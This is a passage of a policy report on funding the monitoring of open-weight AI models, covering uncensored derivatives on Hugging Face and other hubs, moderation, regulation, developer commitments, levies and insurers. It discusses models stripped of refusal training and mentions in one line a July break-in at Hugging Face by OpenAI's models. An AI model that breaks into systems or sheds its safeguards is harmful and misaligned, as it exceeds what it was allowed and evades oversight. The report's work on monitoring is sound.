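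These scanners exist mainly because of the pickle file format, which developers often use to save model weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. An attacker could therefore upload an ordinary model in a file that steals the user's passwords. If a scanner finds something unsafe, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file.

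The Hugging Face documentation lists scans for malware, pickle files and accidentally published passwords, along with two outside scanners. All of them check a model's files, not how the model behaves. A model that will write ransomware for anyone who asks can pass every scan, because its files may contain nothing but numbers.

To test a model's behavior, someone has to load it, give it prompts and judge the answers. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the modified image models they had collected and 18 of the general-purpose models underlying them. They gave each model 34 harmful prompts and had another AI model score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, and the modified ones averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose. The difference is modest, partly because the general-purpose models already produced fairly harmful images.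 Wang and colleagues tested fewer than 1% of the modified models, citing the cost of testing them all.

Hugging Face could run a much simpler test on new text models by asking each one a few dozen questions that a model with working safeguards would refuse. This would probably catch many of the worst cases. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which models stripped of their safeguards complied with 74% of unsafe requests. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to test on a single consumer graphics card. A refusal test would help a monitor choose which models to examine more carefully, though it wouldn't show how capable a model is at hacking or biology.

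### Rules and complaints

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual material involving minors and other illegal content, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It also prohibits content intended to generate malicious code (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend its uploader's account. The policy targets particular harms, so a model merely trained to stop refusing requests doesn't obviously break it.

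Wang and colleagues write that Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion (Hugging Face, *Moderation*). The discussion lets outsiders see whether the company responds. It also warns the uploader, who can copy the files to another site before a moderator looks at them, and it may lead curious readers to the model.

Journalists have found models that this system missed. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reviewed accounts that offered models imitating teenage celebrities and were still active at publication. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked anyone who knew of such content to report it. She didn't answer further questions about whether the company was proactively looking for these models.

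Hugging Face had 655 employees in January 2026, according to Contrary Research's *Hugging Face*, and Latka's *Hugging Face revenue, valuation & funding* estimates that it had 769 by May. Neither figure shows how many employees work on moderation. Sacra's *Hugging Face* puts the company's annual revenue at $150 million as of August 2026, up from $81 million at the end of 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it was nearing profitability.

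Hugging Face could afford a team of twenty monitoring specialists, which would cost about $7 million a year at IFP's rate, or less than 5% of the company's revenue. The team would also need security staff. The July break-in by OpenAI's models is a reason to be careful about storing a list of the most dangerous derivatives at Hugging Face.

### How copies outlast the original

10a Labs, an AI security company, mapped what it calls uncensored models, meaning open text models whose makers deliberately removed their refusal training. It searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 English, Chinese and Japanese search terms, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had uploaded. This produced 17,727 candidates. An AI classifier rejected about 30% of them and sorted the rest.

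The result was 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies were distributed very unevenly. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original.

The people who make uncensored models are mostly different from those who publish compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts made original uncensored models. Of these, 61% made only one, and just 24% also published compressed copies. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all the copies. One of the three takes requests, so users can ask it for a version that runs on a laptop.

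If Hugging Face removes an original uncensored model that has compressed copies on other accounts, a search for the model's name will probably still lead to a copy, which is also easier to run. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals doesn't meaningfully reduce supply, and thinks that action against the few large accounts that post copies would reduce it more.

Hugging Face removed one of the three largest copying accounts after 10a Labs had collected its data. The account had published 936 copies of uncensored models. 10a Labs says that these persist as further copies elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many survived, so the case provides little evidence about how well such a removal works. Removing every large copier would also deprive many people of unrelated models. Another of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of those are copies of uncensored ones.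 Someone else could also compress the uncensored models again.

A less drastic option is to use the parent labels. When Hugging Face removes an original model, it could automatically list every model labeled as derived from it and send the list to a moderator. This would miss unlabeled copies but find accurately labeled ones with almost no effort.

The copying also reduces the work of monitoring. Compressing a model usually changes its behavior only slightly, so a monitor could test each original once and provisionally apply the result to its copies. That would leave 3,471 models to test instead of 11,635. But makers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025, when a tool that automates the work began to spread, and about 338 a month afterward. At an hour per model, one person working full time would now need more than two months to test one month's originals.

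The classifier's error rate is unknown because nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, and the study didn't cover ModelScope or other hubs. The "uncensored" label also doesn't imply criminal use. 10a Labs judged 25% of the 1,643 GitHub applications explicitly malicious and said the others could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The applications include chatbots and document-processing tools as well as hacking programs.

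10a Labs also found that the number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before the surge in originals. It attributes this to Ollama's library, which made uncensored models easy to install. A monitor that ranked models by how easy they are to install might therefore learn more about likely misuse than one that counted uploads.

### From Civitai to CivArchive

Copying between hubs is a bigger problem for image models. Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs with 99 keywords and had an AI model classify the results by their titles, tags, descriptions and sample images. They found 23,947 models advertised for harmful uses as of May 2026. Two experts checked a sample and found that the classifier was correct for 88% of the models it had labeled harmful.

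The study used a broad definition of harm, counting a use as harmful if any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it. About 76% of the models were for sexual images, many of which would be legal in many countries, and 38% were for copying protected characters and other intellectual property. The classifier put 1,105 models in a category for sexual images of minors and 935 in one for imitating real people. The total also counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately. It measures how much material moderators would have to deal with, but is a poor guide to how many different harmful models exist.

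CivArchive accounts for 8,318 of the models, all of which came from other hubs. The site is a catalog that preserves descriptions of models and links to their files, and it publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. Wang and colleagues found that Civitai, a large hub for image models, had already banned and removed 997 of these models, but people could still get them through CivArchive. They make up 12% of the models on CivArchive and about 4% of all the models in the study.

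The timing suggests that strict moderation on one hub can send models to another. On April 23, 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, CivArchive added 79% of the harmful models it gained that month. Uploaders kept using Civitai, which gained 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May, but they, or people archiving their work, seem to have made sure there was a copy elsewhere.

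CivArchive stores few files itself and mostly links to files elsewhere, including 3,820 that 424 accounts have uploaded to Hugging Face. These files are in 942 repositories, of which 80% have a blank model card or none. Only 12% carry the hub's "Not For All Audiences" label. Someone browsing Hugging Face would have little reason to report such a repository, because nothing on the page shows what is in it.

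After payment processors pressured Civitai to ban models that imitate real people, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media found about 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, using a spreadsheet from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. Hugging Face could have done the same search if Civitai had sent it a list of the deleted models.

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they remove. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have identical hashes, so a hub could automatically check each upload against a shared list. This should work well for archived image models, since archivists generally want exact copies. It would do little about the compressed copies in 10a Labs' study, because compressing a model changes the file and therefore its hash. To find those, hubs would also have to share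 the names of removed models and search for models that list them as a parent.

Even a perfect exchange between hubs would not cover the services that run models for their customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models on two such services, whose users don't need to download anything. A list of removed models would be useful to these companies too.

### Openness, reputation and Nvidia

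Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years. More models attract more users, and a reputation for removing them might send developers to a competitor. The company is also committed to openness on principle, as many researchers are, so it is wary of deciding what people may build.

Hugging Face has a reason to remove the worst models, because they could damage its reputation. More than 200,000 companies use the site, and their managers don't want to explain why they rely on one known for deepfake pornography. But this only encourages Hugging Face to deal with problems that become public. A monitoring team that discovered 500 dangerous derivatives nobody had noticed would create bad publicity.

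Payment processors can apply more direct pressure, as the Civitai ban shows, because a hub that can't take card payments may not survive. But they care mostly about sexual content and legal trouble, and have no particular reason to check whether a derivative model has become better at attacking hospital networks.

Nvidia's ownership would add another conflict. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, where it has released more than 500 models, so the hub would be monitoring its own parent company. Nvidia also benefits when many companies run open models on its chips. A portfolio manager quoted by Axios estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven large customers, and some of them are developing their own chips. Evidence that open models are dangerous could lead to restrictions that would hurt this business. Nvidia has joined an industry letter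 opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it didn't want a single dominant investor, according to Fortune. Nvidia now promises to keep the hub open to every developer and says it can help improve safety and model evaluation. More money and computing power would help with testing, but the promise concerns who can use the platform and doesn't prevent Nvidia from deciding which safety findings to publish.

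Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Regulators can attach conditions when they approve mergers, so the review may be an unusually good opportunity to require some form of data sharing.

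### Duties in the EU, UK and US

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's files isn't liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about, as long as it acts promptly once it learns of them. It has to let people report illegal content and explain its removals to uploaders. Online platforms above a certain size must also handle appeals, publish reports on their moderation and send the reasons for each removal to a public database. Hugging Face's policy mentions the out-of-court bodies that settle disputes under the act, which suggests the company considers itself covered.

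The Digital Services Act forbids governments from requiring platforms to search everything users upload. Its strictest rules, including a duty to give approved researchers access to data, apply only to services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reports 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below that threshold, although the threshold also counts visitors without an account.

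In the UK, the Online Safety Act has required services since March 2025 to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content and to remove it once they know about it, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). Ofcom, the regulator, can fine services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. An abusive image is clearly illegal content, but it is less clear when a model that could make one also counts as illegal content.

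Civitai decided not to comply, and in July 2025 it closed its site to visitors from the UK. Its notice, reproduced in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, cited legal risk assessments, age checks and personal liability for staff. Ofcom considers blocking British visitors a legitimate choice, but acknowledges that people can get around such blocks with a virtual private network. The block gave Britain no information about Civitai's models and removed a site that it might have been able to regulate.

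American law gives hubs the most freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil liability for what their users post, though it doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property. Copyright law encourages hubs to remove infringing files when the owner complains. Hubs must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but they don't have to search for it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. This requirement doesn't apply to the models that produce the images.

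The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, Washington was relying on measures such as procurement bans instead of a blanket ban. Hosting liability could easily make monitoring harder. Chinese models are the source of 38% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs identified, and Hugging Face might delete them all to be safe. Many would then move to ModelScope, a hub based in China, where an American monitor would have less access to data and no influence over removals.

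Australia has done the most to regulate hubs specifically. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Australians had downloaded models from platforms such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material. After eSafety raised its concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms for account holders worldwide. Uploaders now have to take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make such material or pro-terror content. If Hugging Face learns of a violation and doesn't act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

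This shows that one determined regulator can change a hub's rules worldwide. But the duty still begins when the company becomes aware of a problem, so it gives the company less reason to look for problems than it could. Australia had earlier dropped some obligations for hubs after feedback that they were disproportionate and infeasible, according to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024). A rule that required a hub to test every upload thoroughly would probably meet the same objection, which would be partly justified.

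### Paying a hub or getting its data

Paying Hugging Face to monitor the models it hosts has practical advantages. Its staff can check any model, including private ones, within minutes of upload and remove it without asking anyone. Hugging Face already has the files, so nobody has to download and store millions of models a second time. No outside organization could run a cheap automated test of refusals on every upload as efficiently.

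The main disadvantage is that the payer would have to trust Hugging Face to report problems that embarrass it or its owner. A contract could require publication, but outsiders would struggle to notice omissions. Hugging Face would also see only what CivArchive, Ollama and ModelScope made public.

The alternative is to require hubs to share data with an independent monitor. Much of the monitoring is already possible without a hub's help, since both 10a Labs and Wang and colleagues worked from public information. Outsiders can even reconstruct download histories from public counts. The main information they lack is which models a hub has removed and who is downloading the ones that remain.

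| Data from the hub | What a monitor could do with it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and declared parents of all uploads | Find copies across hubs | Misses altered files with false labels |
| Daily downloads of each model, by country | Notice which derivatives are spreading | Counts include repeated automatic downloads |
| Removed models and the reasons for removal | Look for surviving copies and check for patterns | Some files may be illegal to possess or test |
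| User reports | Learn about misuse early | Reports may identify victims |

None of this requires the names of people who download models. Many of them have good reasons to want privacy, and a monitor can see that a derivative is spreading without knowing who has it. For files that nobody else may legally hold, the hub could share only their hashes and the reason it removed them.

Data sharing seems the better use of public money. It would let one monitor compare several hubs, which no hub can do alone, and let outsiders check whether a hub had acted on a warning. A government could reimburse the hub's engineering costs, which would be small (five engineers at IFP's rate would cost $1.75 million a year). The rest would go to the monitor, which, unlike a hub, would have no models to promote.

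A data-sharing requirement would have to be light, or hubs might block the country that imposed it, as Civitai blocked Britain. It also wouldn't produce data from a site like CivArchive if the site's operators ignored the law. But many of CivArchive's links lead to files on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's data would show some of what CivArchive distributes.

Model hubs should remain responsible for removals. A hub can respond faster than the monitor and already has procedures for appeals. Many developers, including careful ones, would also worry about a private organization with the power to delete models across the internet. The monitor would only need to send the hub a warning with its evidence, and publish the hub's response after a fixed period, such as 14 days. Hugging Face could still decide to leave the model up, but it would have to give a reason.

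## Releasing developers: commitments and levies

A developer knows its own model better than a hub or a government tester because it has the training data, the earlier versions and the internal test results. It also chose to publish the weights, so there is a fair argument that it should pay for monitoring after release. It could monitor its models itself, as several developers have partly promised. Alternatively, a government could charge developers a levy, which is a compulsory charge that makes an industry fund its own supervision, and give the money to an outside monitor.

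### What developers have promised

Developers have promised much more about the weeks before a release than about the years after it. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published the weights. People have since made hundreds of versions without the safeguards.

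Those versions are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, because its test assumed that someone would remove the safeguards. But the conclusion depended on the tools and rival models of August 2025, and a single test can't show whether it still holds. After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller gpt-oss model. It also turned the gpt-oss weights into safety classifiers, which check content against a written policy. Both efforts are useful, but neither tracks derivatives.

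The American company Thinking Machines tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in a similar way. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, four outside organizations examined Inkling before release, and the company's own staff fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The modified versions were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open models. For the period after release, the company promised grants for safety research and a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping a release. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells outside researchers how to report security flaws, but the company hasn't committed to testing Inkling's derivatives regularly.

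Thinking Machines would rather monitor a model before releasing its weights, and suggests first giving the public access through its own servers so that it can look for patterns of misuse. This is probably the most informative monitoring a developer can do, because the developer can still see what people ask the model to do. But a criminal who knows that the weights are coming soon can wait for them. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with selected partners for only two weeks, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before its deadline for releasing the weights.

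Meta has made the most specific promises about what happens after a model's release. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, Meta says it will publish a report on each frontier model's risks and update the report promptly if something materially changes its assessment. Its examples include a major incident involving the model and a decision to release the weights of a previously closed model. Meta also says it looks for incidents both inside and outside the company.

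These promises apply only to models that Meta classes as frontier AI, either because of their dangerous abilities or because their training took at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Meta also loosened its rule for models that reach the "high" risk level in April. The rule used to be "Do not release," but Meta can now release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. For open weights, Meta says it will test those safeguards against people who can retrain the model, and it has to get that test right before the release.

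### What the EU code requires after release

The EU sets out more detailed post-release commitments in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. These commitments are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Google agreed to sign the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still follow the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it complies.

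A company that signs has to monitor each covered model after release. The code lists methods for it to consider, most of which also work for open weights. The developer can:

- collect feedback and anonymous reports from users
- pay people who find flaws
- search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model
- support outside research and collect information about violations of the model's license.

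Recording users' requests is also on the list, but for an open model this works only on services that the developer itself runs.

The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing what they find, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Publishing the weights counts as giving access, so a developer of an open model could meet much of this commitment without paying for the evaluators' staff or computers.

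The developer has to update its report to the AI Office if evidence undermines its case that the model is safe enough. New tools, better testing methods, or a serious incident involving a similar model could be reasons for an update. The developer also has to update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a better model within a month. The developer makes the first judgment about whether anything relevant has changed. For an open-weight model, the unchanged file would be weak evidence that nothing has if people had since connected the model to better tools.

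Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

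These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The code tells developers to check police reports, news, social media and incident databases, but an attacker running a private copy of the model may leave little for them to find.

Many open models are also too small to be covered automatically. For example, Google reports that its largest Gemma 3 model, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, training took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model as a systemic risk, Google's signature doesn't commit the company to any of this monitoring for that model.

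### How a developer can monitor from outside

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a guide to managing the risks of the most capable open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests three indirect ways for a developer to learn how people use its model after it releases the weights.

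One way to monitor open-weight models is to study abuse on comparable closed services. If people keep trying to use a hosted model to write fraudulent emails, others are probably doing the same with downloaded copies. Z.ai sells access to its own models, so it can look for such patterns among its customers. This method will miss a lot, since the people with the most to hide are the most likely to run the model privately.

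The developer can also examine derivatives on public hubs, which should be affordable. 10a Labs found that people were publishing about 338 new uncensored models a month. If a tenth of them were derived from one developer's models, examining each for an hour would take about 34 hours a month. The developer would still miss derivatives that are falsely labelled or kept on private servers.

Developers can share warnings and help one another respond to incidents. A company that finds an effective way to retrain models for hacking could warn other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same method. This exchange would be more useful if cloud companies and security teams joined, because they investigate actual attacks.

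Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques don't restore the visibility a developer loses. They call the monitoring of open models after deployment "methodologically underdeveloped" and say developers recognize this themselves. They cite Meta, which lists better post-deployment monitoring as an area for future research.

The guide only makes recommendations, so it doesn't commit Z.ai to monitoring its own models, and it doesn't specify who should pay. It reserves the most intensive testing and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems at hacking, so by that measure it wouldn't qualify. For models well below the frontier, the guide recommends simpler tests and more self-governance. This makes sense when a model adds little to what attackers can already do, but it could leave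 a widely used model with hardly any monitoring.

### Why developers don't look harder

A company that finds a fault in its closed model may be embarrassed, but it can fix the fault, which improves the product and lowers the risk of a lawsuit. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the fix helps only those who install it. An attacker has no reason to install it, and may learn from the announcement which version to keep.

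Finding a fault in a released model can also create work for its developer. A developer that has signed the EU code may have to update its report, and once it learns that its model was involved in an attack, it faces a deadline for filing an incident report. Developers that look less carefully for faults have less of this work. A manager with ten safety specialists may, in good faith, assign them to next month's release because they might prevent a problem there, whereas work on last year's release would mostly document problems.

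Developers still have some reasons to monitor models they have released. They can use what they learn from an old model to improve the safeguards of the next one, and companies that sell hosted access want business customers to trust them. Honest users also install corrections, which prevents accidents. These benefits are strongest for a developer's newest models and weaken as customers move on, although old copies continue to circulate.

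The developer can monitor its models well, but someone else would have to check whether it does. It also has little power over people who modify its models. It can sue them for violating its license if it can find them and the license prohibits what they did, but a permissive license may give it no grounds to object.

### Charging the industry for its own supervision

Regulators already make technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines pay an annual fee to the European Commission. The Commission divides its estimated costs among the services it supervises, then adjusts each share according to the number of users. No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the preceding year (European Commission, 2023).

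Euronews (2025) put the fee's total for 2024 at about €58 million, an average of about €2.3 million for each of the roughly 25 platforms the Commission had designated. The Commission hired 51 people that year to work on the act, though recruitment took longer than it expected. The fees it collected in 2023 did not cover all its costs.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that billed them because the Commission had used those decisions to set out its method of counting users. The judges considered this method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a formal regulation that supplements the law (Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* quotes the ruling). The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) also discusses the Commission's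 reliance on user data from third parties.

The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months, so the companies got no immediate refund. This gave the Commission until September 10, 2026, to adopt the method properly. It could do so by amending its existing regulation on fees, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But correcting the procedure doesn't settle whether the fee is fair. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat have brought new cases, partly because the Commission counts the profits of a company's whole corporate group.

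The same dispute would arise over AI. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and also runs a large online shopping business, whereas Moonshot mainly develops AI. If a fee depended on the whole group's profits, Alibaba could owe a lot for releasing a model while Moonshot owed nothing for a similar one.

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, charges companies a fee based on revenue. It divides its costs by the total relevant worldwide revenue of all the companies that have to pay, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own. A company has to pay if its relevant worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, unless less than £10 million of its revenue comes from the UK (Ofcom, *Online safety fees*, 2025). Technology Secretary Liz Kendall accepted the £250 million threshold partly to protect small services (Kendall, 2025, in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*).

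More than 40 companies notified Ofcom for the first year, and it sent invoices in October 2026. Ofcom had earlier indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). At that rate, a company at the threshold would pay £50,000 to £75,000 a year. The first invoices came three years after Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, so a new levy on AI might not pay for any monitoring until the end of the decade.

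A revenue-based fee is harder to avoid than one based on profit, but someone has to decide which revenue counts. Ofcom counts only revenue connected with the regulated parts of a service, and it had to ask some companies for more information about their calculations. This calculation would be difficult for open models because, for example, Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and some unknown part of that may depend on a model it gives away.

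The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, is a monitor that industry funds voluntarily. Most of its money comes from internet companies' membership fees, and larger companies pay more. Members can use its lists of web addresses and image hashes to block child sexual abuse material, so a company has a practical reason to join even if it could leave others to pay.

A similar monitor for open models could offer hubs and cloud companies a list of harmful derivatives, but keeping the monitor independent would be harder. The foundation mainly deals with illegal images that its members don't make and don't want, whereas a monitor for open models would also have to judge its members' own products. A developer that disliked a report could leave, and the monitor would lose its fee.

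### Who would pay $13.7 million

Suppose a government wanted to raise $13.7 million a year, the Institute for Progress's figure for monitoring and evaluation at CAISI, from four made-up developers that all publish open models.

| Developer | Total revenue | AI revenue | Profit or loss | Downloads a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American platform | $200 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion profit | 60 million |
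| American AI laboratory | $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion loss | 40 million |
| Chinese AI laboratory | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million loss | 90 million |
| American startup | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million loss | 10 million |

The revenue-based charges below exempt companies with less than $330 million in revenue, which is about the same as Ofcom's threshold.

| Developer | Charge on profit | Charge on total revenue | Charge on AI revenue | Charge per download |
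|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American platform | $13.7 million | $11.86 million | $3.34 million | $4.11 million |
| American AI laboratory | $0 | $1.78 million | $10.02 million | $2.74 million |
| Chinese AI laboratory | $0 | $0.06 million | $0.33 million | $6.17 million |
| American startup | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.69 million |

**Charging profit.** Only the platform makes a profit, so it pays for everyone. Its bill is 0.027% of its profit, well within the EU's 0.05% limit. Meta and TikTok complained that the EU fee similarly burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). At the 0.05% limit, raising $13.7 million requires $27.4 billion in combined profits. If the platform stopped publishing open models, the levy would raise nothing.

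Under a levy on revenue, loss-making laboratories pay too, but the rate and each company's share depend heavily on which revenue counts. If all revenue counts, the rate is about 0.006% and the platform pays 87% of the total, mostly because of businesses unrelated to its models. If only AI revenue counts, the rate is about 0.033%, slightly above Ofcom's early estimate, and the American laboratory pays 73%.

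**Charging per download.** At just under seven cents per download, the Chinese laboratory owes the most. The startup owes 1.4% of its revenue and the platform owes 0.002%. A per-download charge tracks a model's use more closely than the other charges do, but download counts include repeated automatic downloads. The EU's experience in court suggests that developers would contest any formula based on such a count.

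It would also be hard to collect from the Chinese laboratory. If the laboratory refused to pay and the government charged the others more to make up the difference, the price would rise to about 12.5 cents and the startup would owe $1.25 million. The revenue-based charges depend much less on the laboratory. Under rules like Ofcom's, it would be exempt anyway if it gave its models away and earned very little in the country.

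The government could instead collect the money from hubs, which are easier to find. But $13.7 million is about 9% of Hugging Face's estimated annual revenue. Hugging Face might pass the cost on to its users, who could move to ModelScope.

### Would a levy tax openness?

The most serious objection to a levy is that it could discourage developers from publishing weights. If OpenAI had to pay only for the models it released openly, it could avoid the charge by keeping them closed. People would then lose the benefits of open models, and monitors would have fewer models they could test without permission.

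Some policymakers would prefer to reward openness. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, which makes them hard for other companies to plan around. It proposes legal protection under antitrust law for leading laboratories that cooperate on security. In return, they would have to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A levy that applied only to open releases would work against such a deal.

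One answer is to exempt small developers, which would cost the monitor almost nothing. At the rate for AI revenue in the example, the startup would have paid less than $17,000. An exemption would also spare it paperwork that could easily cost more than the charge. But an exemption doesn't help with large developers, whose decisions about openness have the most effect on everyone else.

A better answer is to charge closed developers as well, so that a company can't reduce its bill by withholding its weights. The Institute for Progress included closed models in its $13.7 million estimate, so charging only open developers that amount would unfairly make them pay for tests of their competitors' products. Closed developers also benefit from the monitoring of open models, because they can use the findings to prepare their own systems for attacks.

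If a closed developer with $60 billion in AI revenue joined the four companies in the example, it would pay about $8.1 million. The American laboratory's share would fall from $10.0 million to $4.1 million. The rate would be about 0.014%, or $136 for every million dollars of AI revenue. Few companies would choose between open and closed weights over a charge that small, and they would owe the same amount either way.

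Large commercial users could contribute too. Cloud companies earn money by running open models for their customers, including models from Chinese developers that might never pay a levy. Nvidia also benefits because people need chips to run the models, which *Open Weight Durability* (2026) gives as a reason that chip companies are well placed to build open models. Charging these companies would draw on money already within American or European jurisdiction and involve some of the companies most likely to have evidence of misuse.

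But the charge should probably apply only to companies that sell large amounts of access to AI models or computing power for AI. A hospital that runs an open model to summarize its records shouldn't have to register with a regulator, and cloud revenue is no easier to divide up than Meta's advertising revenue.

Governments don't seem to have proposed a levy specifically for monitoring open models. The better-known proposals for taxing AI have other purposes. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models could go to the government for redistribution. In the example with four developers, that would raise about $1.2 billion a year, or 90 times what the monitor needs. A government that adopted such a tax could use it to pay for monitoring, but the monitor would compete with every other use of the money.

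### Keeping the companies from controlling the monitor

A levy makes payment compulsory, so a developer can't punish the monitor by canceling its contribution. Who sets the amount also matters. Ofcom must publish its charging principles before it bills anyone, and the UK government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* says these principles must be likely to produce fees that cover Ofcom's costs without exceeding them. Ofcom carries any surplus or shortfall into the next year. A company can dispute its revenue figure, but it can't negotiate a lower rate by being more cooperative.

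The EU reserves its supervisory fees for enforcing the Digital Services Act, which makes them harder to divert. A levy for AI monitoring should be reserved in the same way. A government could still set the monitor's budget very low, and the companies would have good reason to lobby for that. Setting the budget for five years at a time would make this harder, since a single unwelcome report couldn't affect the next year's funding.

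Relying on one large payer is risky even when the law requires it to pay. If the American laboratory in the example provided 73% of the money and then went bankrupt or took the regulator to court, the monitor could soon have trouble paying its staff. A broader group of payers and a reserve large enough to cover a year's work would help. The government should also agree to cover any shortfall while a court considers a dispute.

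The companies shouldn't choose which models the monitor tests or appoint the people who run it. They should have a short time to correct factual mistakes before a report comes out. The EU code's limit of 30 business days, or six weeks, would be too long for open models, because that is most of the time between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Ten business days should be enough for a developer to point out that the monitor used the wrong settings. If the two still disagree, the monitor can publish the developer's response with the results.

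## Insurers

An insurer might pay for monitoring because it loses money when its clients have accidents. If $1 million of testing prevents $2 million in claims, the insurer keeps the difference, at least until competition forces it to lower its prices. Insurers have funded safety work in other industries for this reason. But they can avoid AI claims more cheaply by refusing to cover AI, and many American insurers began to do so in 2026.

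### Crash tests and reactor inspections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit research organization funded by car insurers. In 1995, it began rating how well cars protect people in crashes. Its researchers identify the kinds of crash that kill the most people, design tests that imitate them, and publish a rating for each car model, from good to poor. Few cars did well when IIHS introduced its tests, but almost every new model earned a good rating by the time it updated or dropped them, even though IIHS can't order carmakers to change anything.

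IIHS (2026) reports that insurers gave the institute $600 million between 1999 and 2024, or about $23 million a year. This is well above the $13.7 million that IFP budgets for monitoring at CAISI. Each member pays in proportion to its car liability premiums. IIHS-HLDI's *Membership* says members write 94% of these premiums for private cars in the US, so few insurers benefit without paying.

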